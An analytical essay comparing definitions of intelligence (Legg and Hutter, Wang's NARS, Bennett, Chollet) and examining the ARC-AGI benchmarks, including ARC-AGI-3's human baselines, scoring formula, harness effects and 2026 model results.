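Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, let alone as intelligent as a person. They blamed the test for the result, above all its choice of environments. Good and Evil never reacted to anything the subject did, and each exercise was unrelated to the last, so people couldn't use what they had learned. The environments were also small enough for Q-learning's table to handle. One with 20 cells and ten independently moving figures would have 20¹⁰ possible arrangements, or about ten trillion, and the program would hardly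 ever see the same one twice.

Q-learning also had help beforehand. The researchers tried 400 combinations of its two main settings, running each for 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps, and kept the best. That is about four billion steps of preparation, whereas each person got a page of instructions. Only the two chosen values carried over, so the program started with no information about any particular world, but its settings suited this kind of world.

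The result reflects this test more than Legg and Hutter's formula, which covers every computable environment. The test used only seven small worlds per subject, generated without a general-purpose programming language. The result is also compatible with Legg and Hutter's earlier work, which wondered four years before whether some learning algorithms might score higher than humans. Legg and Veness offer a similar explanation, that the environments had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms better than people.

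Rejecting a test that can't distinguish people from Q-learning is still fair, since plenty of evidence from outside the test shows that people can learn far more. But rejecting it uses human intelligence to check a measure that was supposed to work without it. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wanted future tests to include more social interaction, more reactive surroundings and knowledge that builds up from one exercise to the next. These changes would probably help people, so testers need a better reason for them than wanting people to win. A better reason is that animals and robots also have to deal with others that react to them, and can also use what they learned earlier.

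## Intelligence as adaptation with too little knowledge and time

Legg and Hutter ignored how much computation an agent uses, and AIXI, the agent at the top of their scale, would need an unlimited amount. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, assumes instead that an intelligent system never has enough. His paper *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He points out that intelligence tests have time limits, and that people don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by checking every possibility.

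### What the definition requires

For Wang, a system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly. It has sufficient resources if it also has the time and memory to run that procedure. Someone adding up a restaurant bill has both. A doctor in a busy emergency department often has neither, because no procedure gives a certain diagnosis and there isn't time to run every test.

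Wang wants an intelligent system to work under the doctor's conditions. It must be finite, with limited speed and memory that it must manage itself. It must work in real time, where new tasks can arrive at any moment and an answer loses value the longer it takes. It must also be open to unexpected tasks. Designers may restrict the form of a request, for example to written English, but not its content. These conditions apply to the system's work as a whole, so some of its tasks can still be like working out a restaurant bill.

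No system can guarantee the best answer under these conditions, because the future may differ from the past and the system can't examine every possibility. It can only adapt, by using its experience to predict what will happen and to decide how to spend its time. Wang counts a change as adaptation only if it happens within a single system's lifetime and depends on that system's experience. This excludes evolution, in which variations arise regardless of an animal's experience.

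Wang considers intelligence the opposite of a fixed ability, which people call instinct in animals and computation in machines. A fixed ability is often simpler and more efficient in an environment that hardly changes. Neither works in an environment that constantly changes in unpredictable ways. Intelligence is useful when the environment changes, but not too fast.

Wang judges definitions of intelligence by four tests that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had used for probability. A good definition is close to ordinary usage, exact, useful for research and simple. Because people first used the word "intelligence" to describe each other, Wang would reject any definition that an average person failed. He would also reject one that required specifically human traits, which he compares to defining flying as flying like a bird. He therefore treats humans as his main example of intelligence but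 not as the standard for measuring it.

In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020), Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin found the definition inexact because its meaning becomes clear only through two and a half pages of explanation. The criticism is fair, since the words "adapt to its environment" don't refer to tasks or beliefs. Wang admits that Legg and Hutter's definition is admirably exact, but he thinks it is further from what people mean by intelligence.

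Wang reports that a 2018 survey by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis identified hundreds of definitions of intelligence. He distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes how people already use a word and can be established by a survey, from a working definition, which sets a goal for research and may start with a single team. A vote among experts wouldn't settle how AI research should define intelligence, because a popular definition could still be a poor goal.

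### A sorting program, a chess engine and a language model

A program that sorts names into alphabetical order has no intelligence by this definition. Its designers gave it a complete procedure, and it sorts the millionth list in the same way as the first. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, takes it as an axiom that a system that can't learn isn't intelligent. Xu uses this to argue that people often stop calling a program intelligent once it works because they realise that the developers, not the machine, solved the problem.

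A chess engine is a less obvious case. Its resources are insufficient to follow every line of play to the end of the game, and it often has to move before its clock runs out. But it accepts only chess positions, and a conventional engine doesn't learn from its games. If an opponent finds a way to beat it, the same moves may work again. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang's online book, calls such systems "instinctive" because their design fully determines what they can do.

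Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang draws too sharp a line between intelligence and ordinary computation. Wang describes traditional programs as following a predetermined correct method, but AI researchers have always used heuristics, which replace a hard problem with an easier one whose answer is good enough. A chess engine does this when it estimates who is ahead in a position instead of working out who will win. Rapaport is right that much traditional AI was never meant to find perfect answers, but an approximate rule can be as fixed as an exact one. Wang makes this point about the early programs of Herbert Simon and his colleagues, which relied on heuristics but didn't revise them.

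The hardest case is a language model that has stopped training. Its weights, the numbers that training sets, no longer change. Yet a user can teach it an invented card game, and ten minutes later it will play by the rules. Those rules don't carry over to a new conversation.

Fixed weights alone can't disqualify the model, because Wang's own reasoning system has fixed parts too. Its rules of inference are mostly built in, while the contents of its memory change with experience. One could likewise treat a language model's weights as its fixed part and the conversation as its memory. On that view, the model adapts for as long as the conversation lasts.

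The comparison is limited because a language model also keeps most of its knowledge of the world in its weights. If it learned a false date in training, a user can correct the date for one conversation, but the error will return in the next. In Wang's system, nearly all knowledge of the world stays open to revision. The definition therefore covers the model as a limited case, though it doesn't specify how long a change must last to count as adaptation. Software that saves notes between conversations would make the model more adaptive without changing its weights.

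### Revising a belief in NARS

Wang's system is called NARS, short for Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. An axiom is a statement that a reasoner accepts for good, and NARS has none about the world. It attaches two numbers to each belief to record how much evidence supports it:

frequency = w⁺ / w

confidence = w / (w + k)

Here w is the amount of evidence about the belief, w⁺ is the amount in its favour, and k is a constant, usually 1. Frequency is the proportion of the evidence that supports the belief, and confidence measures how much evidence that proportion is based on. One success in one trial gives a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.5, while 100 successes in 100 trials give the same frequency but a confidence of 0.99.

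Suppose NARS controls a robot that delivers medicine in a hospital. The robot has found a side door open on nine of ten mornings. A cleaner then reports finding it open on one of five other mornings. When two bodies of evidence conflict but don't overlap, NARS adds them together.

| Source | Mornings | Door open | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Cleaner | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
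| Combined | 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

The frequency falls because the cleaner's evidence was mostly negative. The confidence rises, even though the sources disagree, because the robot now has more evidence. Confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change the belief.

Adding up evidence in this way can be slow. If the hospital had locked the door permanently after the robot's first ten mornings, the robot would need to find it locked nine times before the frequency fell below one half. A system that gave more weight to recent mornings would notice sooner, but one morning when the caretaker was late could mislead it. How quickly the robot should revise its estimate depends on how often things really change, which it can't know in advance.

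NARS also has to divide its time, because it usually has many tasks at once and can't finish reasoning about any of them. It does this according to priorities that it updates from experience, and it forgets some of what it has stored, so the same question can get different answers at different times. Wang says that NARS is the wrong choice wherever a designer already has an efficient method. He uses it to show that the definition can guide a design. A test in which NARS learned faster than competing systems would be stronger support for the definition.

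### Experts who don't need to adapt

Monett, Lewis and Thórisson edited a set of commentaries on Wang's article for the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) liked the emphasis on working with too little knowledge and time, but argued that Wang's definition leaves out two kinds of intelligent system.

Crosby and Shevlin call one kind of agent Resilient Experts, which know so much that they rarely face a shortage. Bees, for instance, find their way by landmarks, the sun's position, polarised light and a running record of their own movements, so they still have other methods when clouds hide the sun. The other kind are Fragile Geniuses, such as a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably get food or clothes. Crosby and Shevlin think most people are Fragile Geniuses, since few could feed or shelter themselves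 without modern society. They want the definition to give some credit for succeeding at difficult tasks.

The composer is the weaker example. Nobody has a procedure for writing a great symphony, so the composer works with insufficient knowledge, though only in music. Whether this ability makes up for being unable to cope in a kitchen depends on how much weight we give to music and cooking.

Resilient Experts are more of a problem for Wang's definition. Wang describes intelligence as a capacity, and Rapaport reports Daniel Schlegel's remark that this word is important because without it, an action would stop being intelligent as soon as the agent had mastered it. A surgeon who can remove an appendix by routine still has the capacity to adapt if something unexpected happens. But Crosby and Shevlin also imagine an expert with plentiful knowledge in every domain, which would never need that capacity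 and might not have it. They would call this expert intelligent, while Wang would have to call it instinctive, though the difference might not matter to an employer until the work changed.

Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, calls Wang's definition the most important one so far but finds the word "adaptation" too loose. His examples are sand, which adapts to the shape of a bucket, and species, which adapt by natural selection. Wang's wording already excludes both, because sand doesn't process information and evolution doesn't happen within one lifetime. Thórisson's proposed remedy, which is more useful than these examples, is to require that an intelligent system can adapt under constraints that it or someone else chooses, such as having to wash the dishes without breaking any or to finish them before noon.

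### Bennett's artificial scientist

In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2025) also defines intelligence in terms of adaptation, and describes AGI as an artificial scientist. Scientists fit Wang's conditions because they work on questions with no known method of solution, using limited observations and a limited budget. Bennett regards the number of examples a system needs and the energy it uses as the main bottlenecks in AI.

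Bennett sorts methods for making systems more intelligent into three groups. "Scale-maxing" adds computing power and data, as developers of language models have done. "Simp-maxing" looks for the simplest explanation of the evidence, the principle behind AIXI. His own contribution, "w-maxing", looks for the weakest explanation, the one that rules out the least while still fitting the evidence. He expects AGI to combine all three.

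The hospital robot example shows how the shortest rule and the weakest rule can differ. Suppose six corridors lead to a ward. The robot has reached the ward safely several times by the left corridor, and has slipped once on a wet floor in another. The rule "go left" is short and fits this experience, but permits only one corridor. The rule "take any corridor except the one with the wet floor" is longer and permits five. "Take any corridor" is weaker still, but doesn't fit the robot's slip. If builders then close one of the six corridors at random, "go left" fails one time in six, while the longer rule always permits at least four open corridors.

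Bennett distinguishes a rule's form from what it allows a system to do. A rule's length depends on the language used to write it, which is also why changing the reference machine can reverse a ranking of agents. In a language with a single short word for "any corridor except the wet one", the weaker rule would also be the shorter one, but it would still permit five corridors.

Bennett tested the idea in 2023 on binary addition and multiplication. The program was given only some of the examples and had to choose a hypothesis that would also get the others right. The weakest hypotheses generalised 1.1 to 5 times as often as the shortest ones. This is good evidence that the shortest hypothesis isn't always the best choice, but arithmetic is a small and orderly subject, so the result may not hold in a setting like a hospital.

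Preferring weak rules is also risky. The robot has never tried four of the five corridors that its longer rule permits. If most of them end in stairs, "go left" is the better rule, so preferring weak rules helps only when most untested options are safe.

Weakness also depends on how one counts the options. If the robot can move at ten speeds, "go left at any speed" permits ten combinations of corridor and speed. "Take any dry corridor at walking pace" permits five, although it allows more corridors. Which rule is weaker therefore depends on whether someone chooses to count speeds as separate options.

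### What counts as adapting successfully

Suppose the hospital moves its pharmacy, and the robot responds by driving faster. It now delivers on time but breaks more bottles. Whether it has adapted well depends on how much the hospital cares about speed and breakages, which we can't determine from the robot's movements or surroundings.

Survival alone is a poor measure of intelligence, even in animals, although it seems a natural standard for living things. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, cites the psychologist Robert Sternberg's view that all intelligent behaviour contributes in some way to biological adaptation. But a species can survive for a very long time without its members having to work anything out. Crosby and Shevlin point out that nematode worms and shellfish thrive with very simple strategies, because they have simple goals and live in stable places.

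Wang defines adaptation by the attempt rather than the result, so a system that changes its behaviour sensibly in the light of experience has adapted even if the world then changes and leaves it worse off. *A General Theory of Intelligence* tests for adaptation by whether the system would reach its goal if the future were consistent with its past experience. If the robot has learned from 200 trips that the north corridor is fastest, and a burst pipe floods the corridor on the next trip, the late delivery doesn't count against the robot. An experimenter could apply the test by holding conditions steady after the learning period and checking whether the new behaviour works.

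This separates bad learning from bad luck, which a simple count of successes can't do. But the test still needs a goal, and a person usually sets at least the first one for a machine. Thórisson's constraints make this explicit, since the hospital could tell the robot to be on time and break nothing. Sutton (2020) argues in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* that even whether a machine has a goal can depend on the observer. For example, someone using a thermostat may see it as trying to keep a room warm.

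Rewards don't remove the choice either, because someone decides what earns them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question the assumption that every goal amounts to collecting as much reward as possible, and criticise their field for treating learning as finding the solution to a task instead of as adaptation. Without a task's end point to show whether the learner succeeded, researchers need some other way to tell improvement from mere change.

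Prediction might provide a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes, since a forecast either matches what happens or doesn't. Joseph Chen, of the University of Tokyo, applies Carnap's four tests to six definitions of intelligence, including adaptation to an environment, and finds prediction the most promising. However, he thinks prediction alone doesn't explain how a forecast leads to useful action. A program could correctly predict that a flood will reach its building and do nothing about it. Chen therefore defines intelligence as predicting accurately and being able to benefit from the predictions. As with "adapt", using the word "benefit" still requires someone to decide what is good for a machine.

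Choosing a goal doesn't require a human scale, though. If the goal is to deliver every bottle unbroken, we can compare a person, a robot and perhaps a trained dog by how quickly each recovers after the pharmacy moves. People chose the goal, but none of the scores depends on how well people do. This relies less on human judgement than ranking a machine against a percentile of adults does.

The definition doesn't provide a single score. Wang says one system can be more intelligent than another by acquiring more forms of knowledge, reorganising it in more complicated ways, or adapting more efficiently. A robot that recovers in an hour from a change of layout but never learns to use the lift is ahead in one respect and behind in another. Wang (2022) notes in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* that it may be impossible to rank some pairs of systems, and that people can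 compare a property that has no natural unit.

This definition also changes what superhuman adaptability could mean. Wang accepts that machines may become more powerful than people at particular problems, but he sees no room for a higher kind of intelligence that people couldn't understand, since the machine would follow the same principles as they do. This is only limited reassurance, because people can understand a machine's principles without being able to predict what it will do. Programmers understand the principles of a chess engine, for example, but can't predict its next move well enough to beat it.

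## Intelligence as efficient learning, and the ARC-AGI-3 test

Like Wang, Chollet puts adaptation at the centre of intelligence, but his definition produces a score for how efficiently a system turns existing knowledge and new experience into skills. He later built a series of tests on this idea. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, counts how many moves a system needs to master small games it has never seen.

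### Buying skill

Chollet argues that we can't infer that a machine is intelligent from its skill at a task such as chess, because developers can give a machine skill without giving it the ability to learn. We can reasonably make that inference about a person, because nobody is born knowing chess. A strong human player must have learned it, using abilities that would also help with other things.

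Developers can build the knowledge into a system. An engineer might work out the answer to an IQ-test question and write the solution as a program. The program will answer that question correctly every time, but the engineer did all the thinking.

Developers can also supply enormous amounts of practice. Chollet describes a program that stores every situation it has met together with the right action, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. Developers can generate as many situations from a video game as they like, so even this crude program could eventually play that game very well, though it would still be unable to play any other.

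OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2, came close to this in practice. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took only days for people who weren't champions to find reliable ways to win. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet doesn't object to building a system for one particular skill when that skill is all anyone wants. A company that needs a chess engine, for example, can reasonably build one that does nothing else. He objects to treating such a system as progress towards a machine that can cope with situations its developers didn't foresee.

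### The formula

In Chollet's account, a learner studies a task and produces a "skill program", a fixed set of instructions for doing that task. For example, a method for training game-playing networks is a learner, and a finished network that plays one game is a skill program. He attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the learner.

Measuring the learner starts with a scope, the set of tasks that count. For each task, let S be the shortest program that does it well enough, and let K(S) be the length of S in bits. K(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given X as input. If X already contains most of S, K(S | X) is small.

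Three quantities then describe how the learner came by its skill:

priors: P = (K(S) − K(S | L)) / K(S)

experience: E = (relevant new information received during training) / K(S)

generalisation difficulty: G = K(S | T, L) / K(S)

Here L is the learner before training, and T is the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples. P is the share of the solution that the learner starts with. G is the share still missing after combining the learner's initial knowledge with T.

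Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. In the training data, the point at −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the test point at −0.1, which is "true". A program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right, but that program is longer. Handling unexpected cases takes a longer program than fitting the training data alone, so a learner that keeps only the shortest summary of its past data will do badly on tasks of this kind.

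A task's contribution is its value, times the skill required, times G / (P + E). The formula averages this over the possible courses of training, counting as zero any in which the learner doesn't reach the required skill. Intelligence is the average contribution over all the tasks in the scope.

### Three learners and one card game

Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain card game well is 1,000 bits long, and three learners all come to play it that well. For simplicity, we set the value of the task and the required skill to 1.

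| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.40 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 / 2.0 = 0.20 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 / 1.0 = 0.05 |

A and B each start with 200 relevant bits, such as the idea of taking turns. A learns every fact the first time and needs another 800 bits. B keeps forgetting facts and has to be given many of them again, so it receives 1,800 bits in total and scores half as much as A. C's developers programmed in 900 bits of the game beforehand. C would probably be ready to play first, and so win on the SAI proposal's speed metric, but it scores lowest on this measure.

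C scores low because the top of the fraction is small. Its priors and experience add up to 1, as A's do, because a learner that forgets nothing must get the whole solution either before training or during it. But C was missing only 100 bits when it started, so its generalisation difficulty could not be higher than 0.1. Under this formula, a task adds little to a learner's score if the learner had little left to work out.

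Chollet doesn't count practice against a learner if it teaches the learner nothing. If a fast learner takes in everything from the first ten steps of a hundred-step course and a slow learner needs all hundred, Chollet counts only ten steps against the fast learner, even if it completes the whole course.

Nobody can compute K, so the formula can't be used as it stands. The formula also still depends on the reference machine, since a different language could make the nearest-label rule the shortest one and leave that task with no generalisation difficulty. Chollet intends researchers to approximate the formula, and he recommends comparing systems with similar priors instead of measuring priors exactly.

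### The case for a human frame

Someone has to choose the scope and decide how much each task is worth. Chollet chooses tasks that matter to people, and defends this choice with an analogy to physical fitness. If people ran, swam and did sit-ups, their results would correlate, and a statistician could extract a general factor of fitness. But the human body is useless on the surface of Venus, so even a very fit person couldn't cope with every environment. Chollet thinks the general factor in intelligence tests is just as limited, because those tests contain only tasks that people can do.

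He gives some examples of the limits of human thinking. People are nearly perfect at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They are excellent at fitting shapes together in two-dimensional puzzles, much weaker in three dimensions, and effectively unable to do it in four. These examples are better evidence of human specialisation than LeCun's counting argument, which mostly counted patternless functions. The longest-route problem, by contrast, can be stated in one sentence.

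Chollet concludes from this that intelligence is always tied to some scope, and that researchers can meaningfully assess only the human scope for now. He argues that a human frame of reference is therefore "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

The argument shows that a measure needs a scope, but not that the scope has to be human. A zoologist could choose the tasks of finding hidden food and remembering where it was, then use Chollet's formula to compare crows with robots. Chollet defines priors, experience and generalisation difficulty without mentioning people. Humans affect the measure only through the choice of tasks, the value given to each task and the level of skill that counts as success. Chollet chooses human tasks for a practical reason, which gets weaker as researchers learn to assess other tasks.

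His rules for a fair comparison also make little reference to people. The systems must reach the same level of skill, be able to learn the same tasks, and start with similar knowledge. For comparisons between people and machines, he takes that shared knowledge from a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge. According to the theory, infants start with a few basic assumptions: objects hold together and don't vanish, some things act on purpose, small quantities can be added and compared, and space has distances, insides and outsides. Other primates share most of these assumptions, so a test that relies on them assumes much less about the test-taker than one that uses words or road signs.

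### The earlier ARC puzzles

Chollet published his first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his definition in 2019. Each puzzle shows about three examples of a coloured grid before and after a change. The test-taker must work out the rule and draw the "after" version of a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising solutions doesn't help. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the current test. The best competition score had reached 53.5% by 2024.

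ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. By November 2026, the top scores in ARC Prize's *Results* were 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Some of that progress may be skill that models gained from training on large numbers of similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check its own answers and train on the successes, and can repeat the process millions of times. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet set up with Mike Knoop, believes this happened with leading models, intentionally or not. Its evidence is a passage of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model had received grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours, yet it called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material, but it doesn't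 show how much the exposure raised its score.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 environments, each a turn-based game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. The player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it.

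Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. To keep the games independent of culture, the designers used no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures such as keys and flowers, and avoided conventions such as green for "go". The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

The designers also tested whether the games were different from each other. They looked for a single program that solved two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If they found one, the games probably had too much in common. This test is a rough, practical application of Kolmogorov complexity, which is based on program length.

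Twenty-five of the environments are public. ARC Prize keeps 55 hidden for testing commercial models and another 55 hidden for its competition. The hidden environments are harder and use mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should be of limited help.

### How people shaped the test

ARC Prize hired members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco. The paper reports 486 participants and 414 candidate environments. About ten people tried each environment, with one attempt per person, and ARC Prize considered an environment for the test only if at least two of them finished every level.

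This rule is the basis for ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments, but the statement doesn't mean that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists how many attempts succeeded at each public environment. All ten players who tried one environment finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did. Across all 25 public environments, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and the hidden environments are harder.

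The rule can also admit games that most people would fail. If one person in five can finish a game, the chance that at least two out of ten will do so is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ = 0.62

so it would pass more often than not. On the other hand, a game that a machine could learn easily but no person could finish would never appear. The longest-route puzzle might be a candidate. The selection therefore limits the test to a part of human ability before anyone has scored a machine.

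*momom2's shortform*, a pseudonymous critique, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The critic is right that the human figure follows from the selection and the choice of baseline. But the published rules for choosing environments concern human testers and random play, and do not include picking games that AI models fail. The low AI scores were a real finding, and models have since scored higher, which shows that the rules did not keep scores low.

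### Scoring a game

The score compares the number of moves a system makes on each level with a human baseline, which is the median number of moves among the people who completed that level. If an even number of people completed it, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. People who didn't complete the level are excluded, so the baseline for a late level can come from a handful of players. In the game that two out of fourteen people finished, the baseline for the last level would be the higher of those two players' counts.

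If the baseline is h moves and the system needs a moves, the level score is

(h / a)²

Squaring the ratio of baseline moves to the system's moves penalizes extra moves heavily. A system that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, with a weight of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second, and so on.

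For example, a game might have five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 moves. A system might complete the first four in 10, 10, 20 and 20 moves but never complete the fifth.

| Level | Weight | System's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
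| Total | 15 | | | 4.75 |

The game score is 4.75 / 15, or about 32%. The overall result is the average over all the games.

A system that beats the baseline can earn slightly more than 100% on a level, which helps make up for a slow level. The paper's text gives a maximum of 115%, but its formula limits h / a to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%. The current documentation, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, also sets the maximum at 115%. If a system earned the maximum on four levels and took 20 moves on the fifth, it would score 85% under the documented rule and 96.5% under the paper's formula.

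In either case, a system cannot score above 100% on any game. A system that needs half as many moves as people on every level gets the same score as one that needs a tenth as many. Like the scales based on human ability areas, this one stops distinguishing between systems shortly after they pass people.

ARC Prize has also changed the baseline. It first used the second-best player on each level, but in at least one level an unlucky early choice made it impossible to match that player, however well someone played afterwards. In April 2026 it switched to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Together the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point for both people and machines.

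A more serious weakness is that the score doesn't separate exploring from carrying out a plan. Suppose two levels each take a typical person 10 moves to explore. The solution, once known, takes 40 moves on one level and 5 on the other, so the baselines are 50 and 15. A system that explores for 20 moves on each level and then plays perfectly scores (50/60)² = 69% on the long level and (15/25)² = 36% on the short one, even though it was equally inefficient at learning both.

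ARC Prize already estimates the fewest moves that each level requires once a player fully understands it. Subtracting that number from the moves a system makes would leave the moves it used to learn, and comparing systems by this remainder would remove human performance from the score. The scoring formula is modeled on a measure from robot navigation that already does without a human baseline, because it compares a robot's path with the shortest possible one.

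### From half a percent to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model solved almost none of it. Eight months later, several models scored above 97%.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | None beyond a shared prompt |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
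| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not specified |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not specified |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not specified |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not specified |

A harness is the software around a model that passes it inputs and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines two. The Standard harness carries over from one move to the next only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and it condenses long histories so that the model can continue to use earlier work. ARC Prize's list of results doesn't specify the harness, but it gives GPT-6's Provider Adapter score, so the scores from October and November may not be comparable with the Standard ones.

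The July figure for Claude Opus 5 covers only its "High" level of reasoning effort because the testers did not have time to run the others, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The model still finished five public games that no model had finished before.

Skill at the older puzzles doesn't guarantee success at the games. The models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and their ARC-AGI-2 scores were within about two points. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4% and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6%. Some of that gap could come from different harnesses, but it is too large to dismiss. Exploring an unfamiliar game seems to require something the static puzzles don't measure.

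In its replays, Astra built an internal model of how its surroundings change (a world model) and recorded it in a compact notation it invented as it played. One note, "retract10 to2", was a step in a plan to shorten the mechanism of colour 10. ARC Prize reports that Astra, using the Provider Adapter at its highest reasoning effort, needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median number of moves among people who completed each level, so these figures don't show how Astra compares with the best testers.

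Leading models tend either not to understand a game at all or to understand it and play about as efficiently as a person. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need many more moves than people even after they could finish the games. Methods that rely on brute-force search still waste moves, as ARC Prize had predicted.

### What the harness adds

Astra's full results show that the same model can look like a poor learner or an excellent one, depending on what it can remember.

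| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Cost per game | Provider Adapter score | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $678 | 98.4% | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |

With its memory intact, Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting than at the highest setting without memory. It was also cheaper, probably because it didn't have to work out the same things again after every move.

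OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents a score of 99.9% as evidence that the model "saturates" the test. News reports, including TNW's launch coverage, compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

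OpenAI had complained about the test in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official set-up discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI ran the model with its own memory features and claimed a better result than Claude Opus 5's. ARC Prize replied that a shared set-up without special settings was the fairest way to compare models from different companies.

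Both positions are reasonable because they concern different comparisons. A shared harness compares models with one another under equal conditions. But people taking the test remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so for comparing a machine with people, a set-up that preserves a model's reasoning is closer to the conditions the people had. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

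A harness can also contain the solution. ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had recorded. Another, with "maximum human intelligence" built in, scored 95.3%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Both deliberately demonstrate Chollet's warning, since the intelligence in them comes from their designers.

Most harnesses fall between these cases. Researchers at Duke University designed one while looking at three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one further game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score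 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 95.4% with this harness, without retraining. The researchers also reran games that went badly and kept the better score, which a person with one attempt could not do.

The Provider Adapter contains no advice about games. Its memory features are ones OpenAI offers for any long task, so it is fair to count them as part of the system. The Duke and Zeng harnesses include more of their designers' ideas about how to approach such games, so it is harder to say how much of the adapting the model did. ARC Prize's rule of thumb is to discount anything prepared specially for the test. ARC Prize also predicted in the paper that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside commercial systems.

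### Moves, money and practice

ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves that affect the game, so a model can reason at any length or retry a calculation many times without losing points. The Standard and Provider Adapter scores therefore measure how much a system learns from each interaction, but not how much computation it uses to learn.

Measured by cost, however, the human testers were more efficient than Astra. ARC Prize paid each tester $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, or $12.78 a game before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, 27 times as much.

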